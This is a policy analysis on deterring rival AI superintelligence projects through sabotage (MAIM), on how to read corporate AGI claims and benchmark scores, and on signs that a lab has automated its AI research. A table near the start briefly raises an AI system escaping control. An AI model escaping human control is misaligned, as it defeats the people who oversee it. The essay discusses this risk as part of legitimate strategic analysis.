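In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that they think make nuclear deterrence effective and ask whether MAIM shares them. The table lists their doubts alongside answers from MAIM's defenders.

| Nuclear deterrence | Doubt about AI | Defenders' answer |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is a clear red line | Gradual progress has no such moment | A recursion is one, and lines can be vague |
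| States see an attack coming | States may hide projects, and rivals may misjudge the danger | Any race to superintelligence has this problem |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods | The risk of sabotage deters even if no one can attribute it |
| Weapons survive to strike back | No one knows if this would hold against advanced AI | MAIM does not rely on retaliation |
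| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Owners can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere | Partial disruption still slows a rival and shows resolve |
| Weapons stay under control | An AI system might escape | This danger is a reason to stop a recursion |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think in these terms | Norms will change as officials see the stakes |

The answer on retaliation is convincing. A state that sabotages a project in advance does not need weapons that survive a first strike, as nuclear deterrence does. The answer on attribution is only partly right. A developer may hesitate if it expects sabotage, even without knowing who would carry it out. But Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some methods because those methods leave few traces. Training runs are also unpredictable enough that sabotage can look like an ordinary fault, so a company may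 blame its own engineers for a failed run and not take it as a warning.

The critics have the stronger argument about red lines and visibility. In reply to Wildeford and Delaney, one of MAIM's authors wrote that a recursion would probably take months and that rivals could detect it. MAIM depends on this forecast, but no one has yet observed such a process from outside.

### What sabotage could achieve

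Even a state that recognised the right moment to act might achieve little. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers monitor their training runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. MIRI therefore expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND had already questioned whether MAIM could work in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of the three later wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

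Rehman and colleagues also ask why the threat would make a state stop. The worst that sabotage alone can do is take away the project, which the state would also lose by giving it up. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the state, and sabotage would succeed nine times in ten. Carrying on is then worth 10 on average and giving up is worth nothing, so the state carries on unless doing so would bring other losses greater than 10. To make those losses large enough, the other side might have to threaten something besides the project, which is why MIRI thinks MAIM would drift towards punishment and a higher risk of war.

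Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer to this, which is to threaten only the most dangerous methods. Suppose the state could instead run a slower programme under human direction, worth 30, that no one would attack. It would do better to choose that than to attempt a recursion worth 10 on average. But this works only if rivals can tell the two apart. If they sabotage the slower programme just as effectively, its value falls to 3, which could push a cautious state back towards the recursion that its rivals wanted to prevent.

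A trigger matters much less for milder actions such as covert sabotage. In the threshold model, a strike was worthwhile only if p, the chance of the danger, was above 0.4. With the same loss at stake, a covert operation that removes only a tenth of the danger, at a cost of 0.5, is worthwhile once p passes 0.05. A government that put p at 0.1 would therefore start sabotaging at once but would not bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly observe that real agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI or prepare cyberattacks against its data centres.

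A crisis might start with the discovery of sabotage that had been going on for months. The discovery would happen on a particular date, and it could become public even if the project itself stayed secret. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that a rival would take early, limited attacks as a sign that it had crossed a line. The rival might instead decide that it was being attacked for doing what everyone else was doing.

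### Whether a state would attack

MAIM is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats it as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop their rivals from racing to superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney are sceptical of that forecast. They wrote in 2025 that most people saw training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, but it was already at war with the United States.

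Wildeford and Delaney also argue that fear of retaliation could deter an attack. A 2018 American policy document allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would be taking a grave risk even on the third rung of the ladder. Its leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, especially if they expected to stay close behind by stealing American models. A defender of MAIM, commenting under the essay, accepted that states would have less reason to attack if they were confident the gap between them would stay small, but added that a recursion could turn a gap of a few months into a very large difference in capability.

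Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a state would attack because cyberattacks might not be enough to eliminate a rival's AI programme. They allow an exception when a rival is visibly on its way to a decisive advantage, and compare that case to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* goes further and argues that nuclear weapons no longer deter a state that thinks losing the AGI race would be worse than nuclear war. So far, neither the United States nor China has acted as though it sees the race that way.

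Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They reached this judgement by identifying the variables that create pressure for preventive action and applying them to three scenarios. They found that a state would be relatively more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of the paper, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks, which can include action short of war.

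In the threshold model, the monopolist might be more willing to attack because it already has AGI. It knows what AGI can do and no longer has to rely on forecasts, so it may be surer of the danger from a rival's AGI. If AGI has improved its defences, retaliation would also do it less harm. But a rival close enough to threaten the monopoly may already have copied its work to many places, which would make an attack less effective.

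The history of nuclear weapons fits the finding fairly well. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Bertrand Russell's proposal to attack the Soviet Union before it became too strong, and American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. In both cases the West already had the bomb and wanted to keep someone else from getting it. Most analysts believe Israel also had the bomb when it attacked reactors in Iraq and Syria. The best-known attack meant to stop an enemy from getting the bomb first was the 1943 raid on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, during a war that had begun years before.

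If the same pattern holds for AI, the more dangerous event may come after one country has AGI, when its leaders learn that a rival is about to have it too. Proponents and critics of MAIM have mostly discussed the opposite case, in which China attacks to stop the United States from building AGI first.

All of this depends on what leaders believe about AGI. In discussing the RAND research, the newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma for advisers. Officials need to understand how powerful AI may become to prepare for it, but convincing them could also make a preventive attack more likely. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar tradeoff. Officials who dismiss superintelligence may be less likely to start a war over it but more likely to neglect the danger of losing control of it.

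A war over AI might also begin over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its own. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to raise the chance that a crisis over the island turns into a war.

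## Public claims of AGI and surprise model releases

A company's own announcement is the easiest evidence of AGI for a rival government to obtain. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI began releasing a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he thought AGI had arrived. A near-perfect score on a test with "AGI" in its name seemed to support his claim.

### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

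The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. Each game has a 64-by-64 grid and no instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the rules in harder ways. *Schema* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark, counts 25 public games, 55 private games that the foundation uses to test models, and 55 reserved for a competition.

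The scoring rewards fast learning because the foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), for each level a model completes, the scorers divide the human baseline number of actions by the model's and square the result. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that needs four times as many gets about 6%. The baseline comes from tests on about 500 members of the public.

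### Two scores on the same day

A language model retains nothing between requests unless the program around it, called a harness, feeds its earlier work back to it. In ARC-AGI-3, the harness shows the model the state of the game, carries out its moves and determines what it retains from earlier steps.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write for itself. Astra scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long sessions. Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. With effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapter, far above its best result on the Standard harness.

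ARC Prize regards both scores as valid but measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the adapter shows how well a model does with its maker's own tools. But the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, which Astra did not do.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later pointed out that the lower figure came from the Standard harness, and the outlet admitted that it had made the same comparison itself. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, had already described how much the company's own memory features helped Sol. The press exaggerated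 the jump, but it was large on any fair comparison, and ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change".

Other tests showed no such step. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, lists scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Astra scores 61.2, Sol 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 65.7. A foreign analyst trying to judge whether American AI had risen above its earlier trend could have found support for either answer in the announcement.

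### From a score to "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI claimed in its announcement that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, with a footnote about the harness. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. The AGI claim came from Brockman's press briefing, and it appeared stronger or weaker depending on which of his remarks a reporter chose.

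Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes him saying "I think we're there." The technology writer M.G. Siegler cites a report that Brockman, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Headlines left out these differences. An intelligence officer briefing a minister on whether OpenAI had declared AGI could not have given a straight yes or no.

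Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train Astra, went further than OpenAI and posted on 6 September that AGI had arrived. The Blaze's *OpenAI's newest model is all techies want* (2026) notes that Huang had made a similar claim in March. It adds that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described Astra as a milestone on the way to "personal AGI" without calling it AGI.

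ARC Prize also declined to endorse the claim, writing "We are not claiming that it is AGI" because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, objected that Huang had offered no definition of AGI and too little evidence. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la AGI* reports that Marcus thought Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage. Brundage expects very fast progress, so the list was not written only by sceptics.

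Some critics distrusted the numbers themselves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which became 99.9% at launch. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed this and other shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning a test under slightly different conditions to find the best score. This change may have a simpler explanation, since ARC Prize's results include both numbers, 98.6% at Astra's maximum effort setting and 99.9% two settings lower, and OpenAI says it reports the best score at any setting. Picking the better run added 1.3 points, much less than the 37 points added by the choice of harness.

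### How governments responded

American officials reviewed Astra before its release and, by Brockman's account, asked for no changes. But an executive order of June 2026 made such reviews voluntary and ruled out compulsory approval, so, as The Next Web notes, officials could not have withheld approval. Because the review took place before Brockman made his claim, it also cannot show how Washington received it.

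The White House had been more forceful about the previous model. In June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners because of the model's advanced capabilities, according to CNN's report in Egypt Independent, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) adds that officials wanted to approve access customer by customer because of security concerns. The model's capabilities were enough to prompt the request, whether or not anyone called it AGI.

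Neither Axios nor The Next Web reported on launch day that any government was treating the AGI claim as a security event, and neither mentioned a response from Beijing. Same-day coverage is poor evidence of what Chinese officials concluded over the following weeks, and any serious assessment would probably be secret. Still, the known American interventions concerned specific capabilities, especially hacking, for which OpenAI had given Astra its highest risk rating.

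### DeepSeek's R1 and the "Sputnik moment"

A model release can cause alarm without any claim of AGI. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published the model's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware could run it and check its performance. A week later Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, almost $600 billion, which was a record one-day loss at the time. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry.

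Nvidia's shares fell in large part because DeepSeek's low training cost made investors worry that AI companies would need fewer chips than expected. DeepSeek had put the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, at about $5.6 million. That figure excluded staff, earlier experiments and hardware purchases, and DeepSeek had published it a month earlier, in December. By late January, DeepSeek's app was at the top of Apple's American download chart, and investors who had ignored the technical report could see that others were paying attention. A public event can therefore move people who already had access to most of the evidence.

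R1 was impressive but roughly on trend. It came four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, at the short end of the gaps Epoch AI has measured between American and Chinese models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that week that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its low cost was about what one would expect when the price of a given capability was falling roughly fourfold a year. He thought the novelty was that a Chinese company had been first to show the expected saving. Amodei ran a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but Epoch's measurements also suggest it was roughly on trend.

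The reverse happened with GPT-5 in August 2025. RAND Europe notes that many commentators found the model underwhelming and some declared that AI progress was stalling, although its scores on several widely used benchmarks were in line with the trend. The improvement over GPT-4 was comparable to GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3, but it was less noticeable because OpenAI had released many models in between. Public surprise depends on what people last saw and what they expected, so it is a poor guide to how fast a rival is advancing.

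Governments responded to R1. Italy ordered DeepSeek's app blocked on privacy grounds, and Taiwan and Australia barred it from government systems. Members of Congress cited DeepSeek when they called for limits on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. The Trump administration restricted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. The $500 billion Stargate data centre project, which Trump announced the day after R1's release, was not a response, because the project had been in preparation for much longer. The release was a source of pride in Beijing, and DeepSeek's founder attended a meeting of business leaders with Xi Jinping in February 2025.

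The comparison with Sputnik is more apt than Andreessen's critics might admit. In both cases, a rival's public success surprised Americans more than it should have, and the US government responded with policy rather than force.

### Why a declaration is a weak signal

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that work largely on their own and outperform people at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize's definition is based on how efficiently a system learns. Astra could meet ARC Prize's definition but not OpenAI's, for example if it mastered new puzzles quickly but made too many mistakes to replace an accountant. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business tasks.

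Executives have commercial reasons to claim AGI, and each claim makes the next one less informative. Suppose that a company with a dangerous system would claim AGI with probability 0.9, and that a company with a very good but not dangerous model would do so with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the claim would raise a government's estimate of the danger from 0.10 to only 0.14. If such claims became more common and the second probability rose to 0.8, the estimate would reach only 0.11. A company that had built a dangerous system might then struggle to convince anyone that it had.

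These problems matter more when a government wants to write AGI into a law, a treaty or a red line, because it needs a test that its opponents can run and get the same result. Benchmark scores can depend on the harness. If two states had agreed on a limit of 80% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have crossed it on one harness and stayed below it on the other. A limit based on profits would be easier to audit, but it would be reached much too late, since a state could use AGI for military purposes without selling it. A panel of experts could weigh many kinds of evidence, but each side would want to choose the experts.

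### The Microsoft panel

One contract did give an expert panel this job. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it obtained rights to OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technology, so the arrival of AGI would affect what Microsoft was entitled to. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies tried to make this workable. A 2023 agreement reportedly tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. OpenAI could declare AGI on its own, and Microsoft worried that it would do so too early, according to Fortune (2025).

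In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, so OpenAI had an incentive to declare it early and Microsoft had one to dispute the claim.

That arrangement appears to have ended on 27 April 2026. Under the new terms OpenAI (2026) announced, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a cap, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison inferred that the clause had ended, and The Decoder reported that it had. Brockman supported that reading in September when he said that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

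The panel would have given outsiders a dated verdict from people who did not work for OpenAI, which they now lack. But it might not have been much use to a foreign government, because the companies had designed the procedure to divide money between them and never published their full contractual definition of AGI. A verdict under the profit test would have revealed more about OpenAI's expected earnings than about the military balance.

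### What could give a claim force

An endorsement of an AGI claim by the American government would attract more attention than a remark at a press briefing, but other governments would ask whether it was independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating advanced AI have been reporting informally to the White House, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence. Beijing could dismiss an endorsement from the centre as propaganda. It might equally read the endorsement as a sign of what the president believed, which could alarm it even if the science was poor.

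Actions that require a sacrifice are harder to dismiss. The White House's request that OpenAI restrict GPT-5.6 put an American company's sales at risk, so it was better evidence of official concern than praise would have been. OpenAI also made a sacrifice when it later abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. But a company may hold back a model because it is unreliable rather than powerful, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

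The most persuasive endorsement would probably come from a rival's own scientists. If Chinese researchers tested an American model and told their leaders that it was AGI, the leaders would not have to trust OpenAI or Washington, just as Americans in 1957 did not have to trust Moscow about Sputnik. Suppose the researchers would make such a report with probability 0.5 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not. Their report would raise the estimated probability of danger from 0.10 to about 0.53, above the threshold of 0.4 for a strike in the earlier example. This assumes that the researchers are unbiased, but scientists who want a larger budget may overstate a foreign lead. They would also have trouble testing the most worrying abilities, because the version of Astra sold to the public refuses advanced hacking tasks.

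### The five tests

| Test | Brockman's claim about Astra | DeepSeek's release of R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible to outsiders? | The claim was, but the unrestricted model was not | Yes, anyone could run the model |
| Sharply dated? | Yes, but the model already existed | Yes, though the alarm came a week later |
| Attributable? | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence of future power? | Weak | Moderate, as proof that China was close behind |
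| Time and means to act? | Very little against Astra itself | None against R1 itself |

Both events do well on the first three tests, because companies want publicity for their products. The last test is the main obstacle to preventive action. By the time a company announces a model, training is finished and copies may be running in many data centres. A strike could destroy some of the computers, but the company would still have the weights. R1 is the extreme case, because people all over the world had downloaded it within days and no attack could have destroyed every copy. In the threshold model, s (the share of the danger that a strike would remove) would be close to zero.

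Rivals could prevent more if the claim were about a model still in training rather than a finished one. If a company announced that its next system would be AGI and gave a date, and its government then took control of the project, a rival would have a warning and a deadline for acting, though it would still have to decide whether to believe the forecast.

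## Signs that a rival has automated its AI research

A rival may worry less about a finished model than about the process that produced it, because automated AI research might start an intelligence explosion, which could turn a small lead into a large one. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict many years of progress at the current rate would then fit into months, and adds that the national security implications could be enormous. Many strategists therefore treat automated research as a more important threshold than AGI itself.

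### From faster research to a shift in power

Faster research does not have to feed on itself. Suppose AI doubles the pace of progress and the pace then stays the same. Each calendar year brings two years of progress at the old rate. In a feedback loop, by contrast, progress raises the pace further. Let x be the progress made so far, measured in years at the old rate, and let each such year multiply the pace by g. Then

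dx/dt = 2 × gˣ

If g is 1, there is no loop and x reaches 2 after a year. If g is 1.2, x reaches about 2.5, and if g is 1.5, about 4.1. With g at 1.5, the equation gives infinite progress after about 15 months. In practice, chips, electricity or time for experiments would run short first, but nobody knows how soon.

The difference matters for the earlier bargaining example, in which a rising state's chance of winning a war went from 30% to 70%. When the shift took four years, the declining state did better by keeping the peace. If military power kept pace with AI progress, which is a generous assumption, doubling the speed of AI progress would complete the shift in two years. Peace would then be worth about 5.5 to the declining state, slightly less than the 5.6 it could get by fighting. A loop with g at 1.5 would complete the shift in one year, and peace would be worth less than 5.

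Outsiders would struggle to distinguish a feedback loop from a one-off gain early enough for it to matter. After six months, the loop with g at 1.5 has produced about 1.3 years of progress, compared with one year at the steady doubled pace. That difference is about four points on Epoch AI's index, less than the uncertainty around a single leading model's score.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

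Anthropic was one of two American developers that published figures on automation in September 2026. It announced that Claude, its family of models, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. According to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, Anthropic divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task, from designing experiments to repairing a broken training run, and rated how much of each task Claude did every month. It drew on Slack messages and other internal records.

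The ratings use a scale that Epoch AI devised, from 0 for no AI involvement to 5 for full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes levels 3 to 5. At level 3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it leads, completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find a problem, then develop, test and deploy a solution with no human involved. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 1% in March. The share then rose to 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and, in August, 26%. By then more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

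The boundary between collaborating and leading is unclear even to people who do the work. Anthropic used Claude to make the ratings and compared a sample with the judgements of its staff. Claude and the staff agreed exactly 59% of the time and came within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two staff members who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. The trend is probably real, since a rise from 1% to 26% is too large for inconsistent ratings to explain, but the figure for any one month could change considerably under a slightly stricter definition of leading.

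The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. If the 26% were a share of researchers' time, and Claude did that part instantly without supervision, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The true gain could be smaller because people spend time checking Claude's work, or larger because Claude also helps with the other 74%.

OpenAI claimed to have built an automated research intern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI had announced the goal a year earlier, and by its own assessment it met the deadline. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

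The best-known figure in OpenAI's account is that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself, writing code and running programs. A workday is eight hours, so 3.1 agent-workdays is about one agent running around the clock for each person at work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents and does not show how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on an approach that fails counts as much as one that solves the problem in that time.

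OpenAI's success rates are more informative. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and grouped tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents also did very little high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

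Anthropic measured who leads each kind of work, while OpenAI measured agents' hours and success on particular requests. A foreign analyst couldn't use these figures to tell which company had automated more of its research.

### How much faster research has become

A rival would mainly want to know how much faster the models are improving, which is harder to measure than the use of agents. Anthropic had reported an eightfold rise in its code output, but the extra code may lead to few additional discoveries. In a discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa, one commenter suggested that a team might test ideas faster without finding good ones any more often. Human review can also slow the work, and The Decoder reported in June that checking code had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

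In a public risk report in August, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

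That difference of 0.03 mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. All of them had far better information than a foreign government would have, yet they still disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold.

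METR published its own estimate on 5 November. Its staff had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and had interviewed about 15 employees. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Tom Cunningham and three colleagues estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty.

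The benchmark evidence depends heavily on which models an analyst includes. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, its models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's was higher mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the ratio falls to 1.4 when METR adds models from other companies. That lower figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind in 2025 and partly catching up. It may be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models to do well on these benchmarks.

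The estimated speedup also depends on where the analyst places the break. In an earlier analysis of its own models, Anthropic found that growth was 1.86 times faster if the break came with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times faster if it came one model later. If the break is placed late, a short run of good results can look like explosive growth.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) had not caused the acceleration. It also found no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. The evidence fits either a feedback loop or a single jump. Writers at Scheme, whose argument Globaia summarises, suggest that the jump may have come from one larger training run and that the real speedup may be only 1.2 to 1.5 times. In that case, they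 would expect superintelligence around 2030 rather than 2027.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives more weight to the feedback loop. If the doubled pace continued without further feedback, AI would make roughly two years' worth of progress in 2027. In the project's model, feedback raises this to four or five. All six of its forecasters now expect that in 2027 an AI system will be able to do all of an AI company's coding and match the research judgement of the company's best people. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, and they describe the analysis as highly preliminary.

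None of this required full automation. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. A government that waited for the first model built entirely by AI might therefore miss much of the shift in power, but reacting to any speedup would have meant having grounds to act in almost every month of 2026.

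### A rival that publishes nothing

A secretive lab would not provide an automation index or invite evaluators. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that only direct evidence from inside AI companies can. Without such evidence, an intelligence service would have to infer the state of the lab's research from leaks and whatever the lab could not hide.

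The public record is misleading even for American companies. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument is much harder to make when unreleased models are included.

### Computing and electricity

A company that thought its AI could do useful research would have a reason to give it chips that would otherwise serve customers. Outsiders might notice tighter usage limits, higher prices or slower answers. Those changes would suggest that the company expected to gain more from internal research than from sales, but a chip shortage, a surge in demand or a conventional training run could also cause them.

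A company can also move a lot of computing internally with little change in the total. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analysed fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2%. If the company had been moving chips into automated research, someone watching its total computing use would have seen almost no change.

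A developer could hide a shift of computing from customers to AI research by serving customers with smaller models that need fewer chips, or by renting extra capacity through another company. Even invited evaluators may not learn how a developer divides its computing. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split computing between capabilities and safety research before the evaluator METR had reached any conclusions.

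A sharp rise in a laboratory's electricity use, without similar growth in its products or customer traffic, is another clue. Customer demand tends to follow waking hours, while research agents can work all night, so steady power use overnight may be a sign of automated research. But conventional training runs also continue overnight, and a newly built data centre may draw power for months while engineers test it. Satellites can help estimate how much power a site uses, but they can't show what its chips are computing.

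The agents may not use much electricity. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. If each kept one chip busy, at 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, they would need 45 megawatts, a small part of what a large AI data centre uses. Their experiments could need far more, but human researchers run the same kinds of experiment. A developer could make its electricity use still harder to interpret by spreading the work over several sites, generating its own power, or filling quiet hours with customer jobs that can wait.

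### Publications and hiring

A halt in publishing has revealed a secret project before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb, and he was right. His inference was strong because those scientists had published freely until then and had no commercial reason to stop.

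AI companies do have such a reason. OpenAI withheld the size and design of GPT-4 in 2023, and competitors have kept similar details to themselves. When nearly every company publishes less, one company's silence is weak evidence of automation. A change might be more revealing in China, where leading companies have increasingly released open models, as Jason Ross Arnold notes in AI Frontiers. If one of them closed its models and its best-known researchers stopped publishing in the same month, analysts would certainly notice, but the company might only be trying to earn more money. A careful developer could also avoid attention by continuing to publish older or less important results.

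Concealment can also be informative. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful in reaching its conclusions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drove the speedup would hurt the company commercially and could help others go faster. A foreign intelligence service could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had information worth stealing.

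Hiring is a slower indicator. Automation might reduce a laboratory's need for junior programmers and increase its need for people who check the work of AI. If human review has become the bottleneck, as at Anthropic, a laboratory might recruit many reviewers while advertising few research jobs. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. Yet companies also stop hiring when money is short, when they have bought another company with the staff they need, or when they have moved a team abroad. A laboratory with something to hide could also leave old job advertisements online and keep paying researchers it no longer needed, since their wages would cost little compared with the chips.

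### Releases and efficiency

A company may have automated its research if its new model improves on its previous one by much more than the time between them would explain. According to Globaia, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on Epoch AI's index in November 2026. The record in June had been 162.5, and at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, five months would have raised it to about 168. That put the new model about five months ahead of the trend.

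An intelligence analyst would look for this sort of jump, but it is weak evidence by itself. Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds models and tests, so older scores can move by a few points. A larger training run could also produce a jump. METR had seen Anthropic's internal figures, so it could set aside faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the company's acceleration. A rival would lack those figures. MIRI adds that developers can improve a model considerably after its main training, through further training or better software around it, in ways they don't fully foresee.

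A developer can easily hide a jump in capability by holding the model back. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's assessment covered three recent internal models whose training runs ended between July and October. Anthropic had commercial and safety reasons not to release a model as soon as it was ready. A company that wanted to hide its progress could release a weaker version on the usual schedule, so that public scores kept rising in a straight line.

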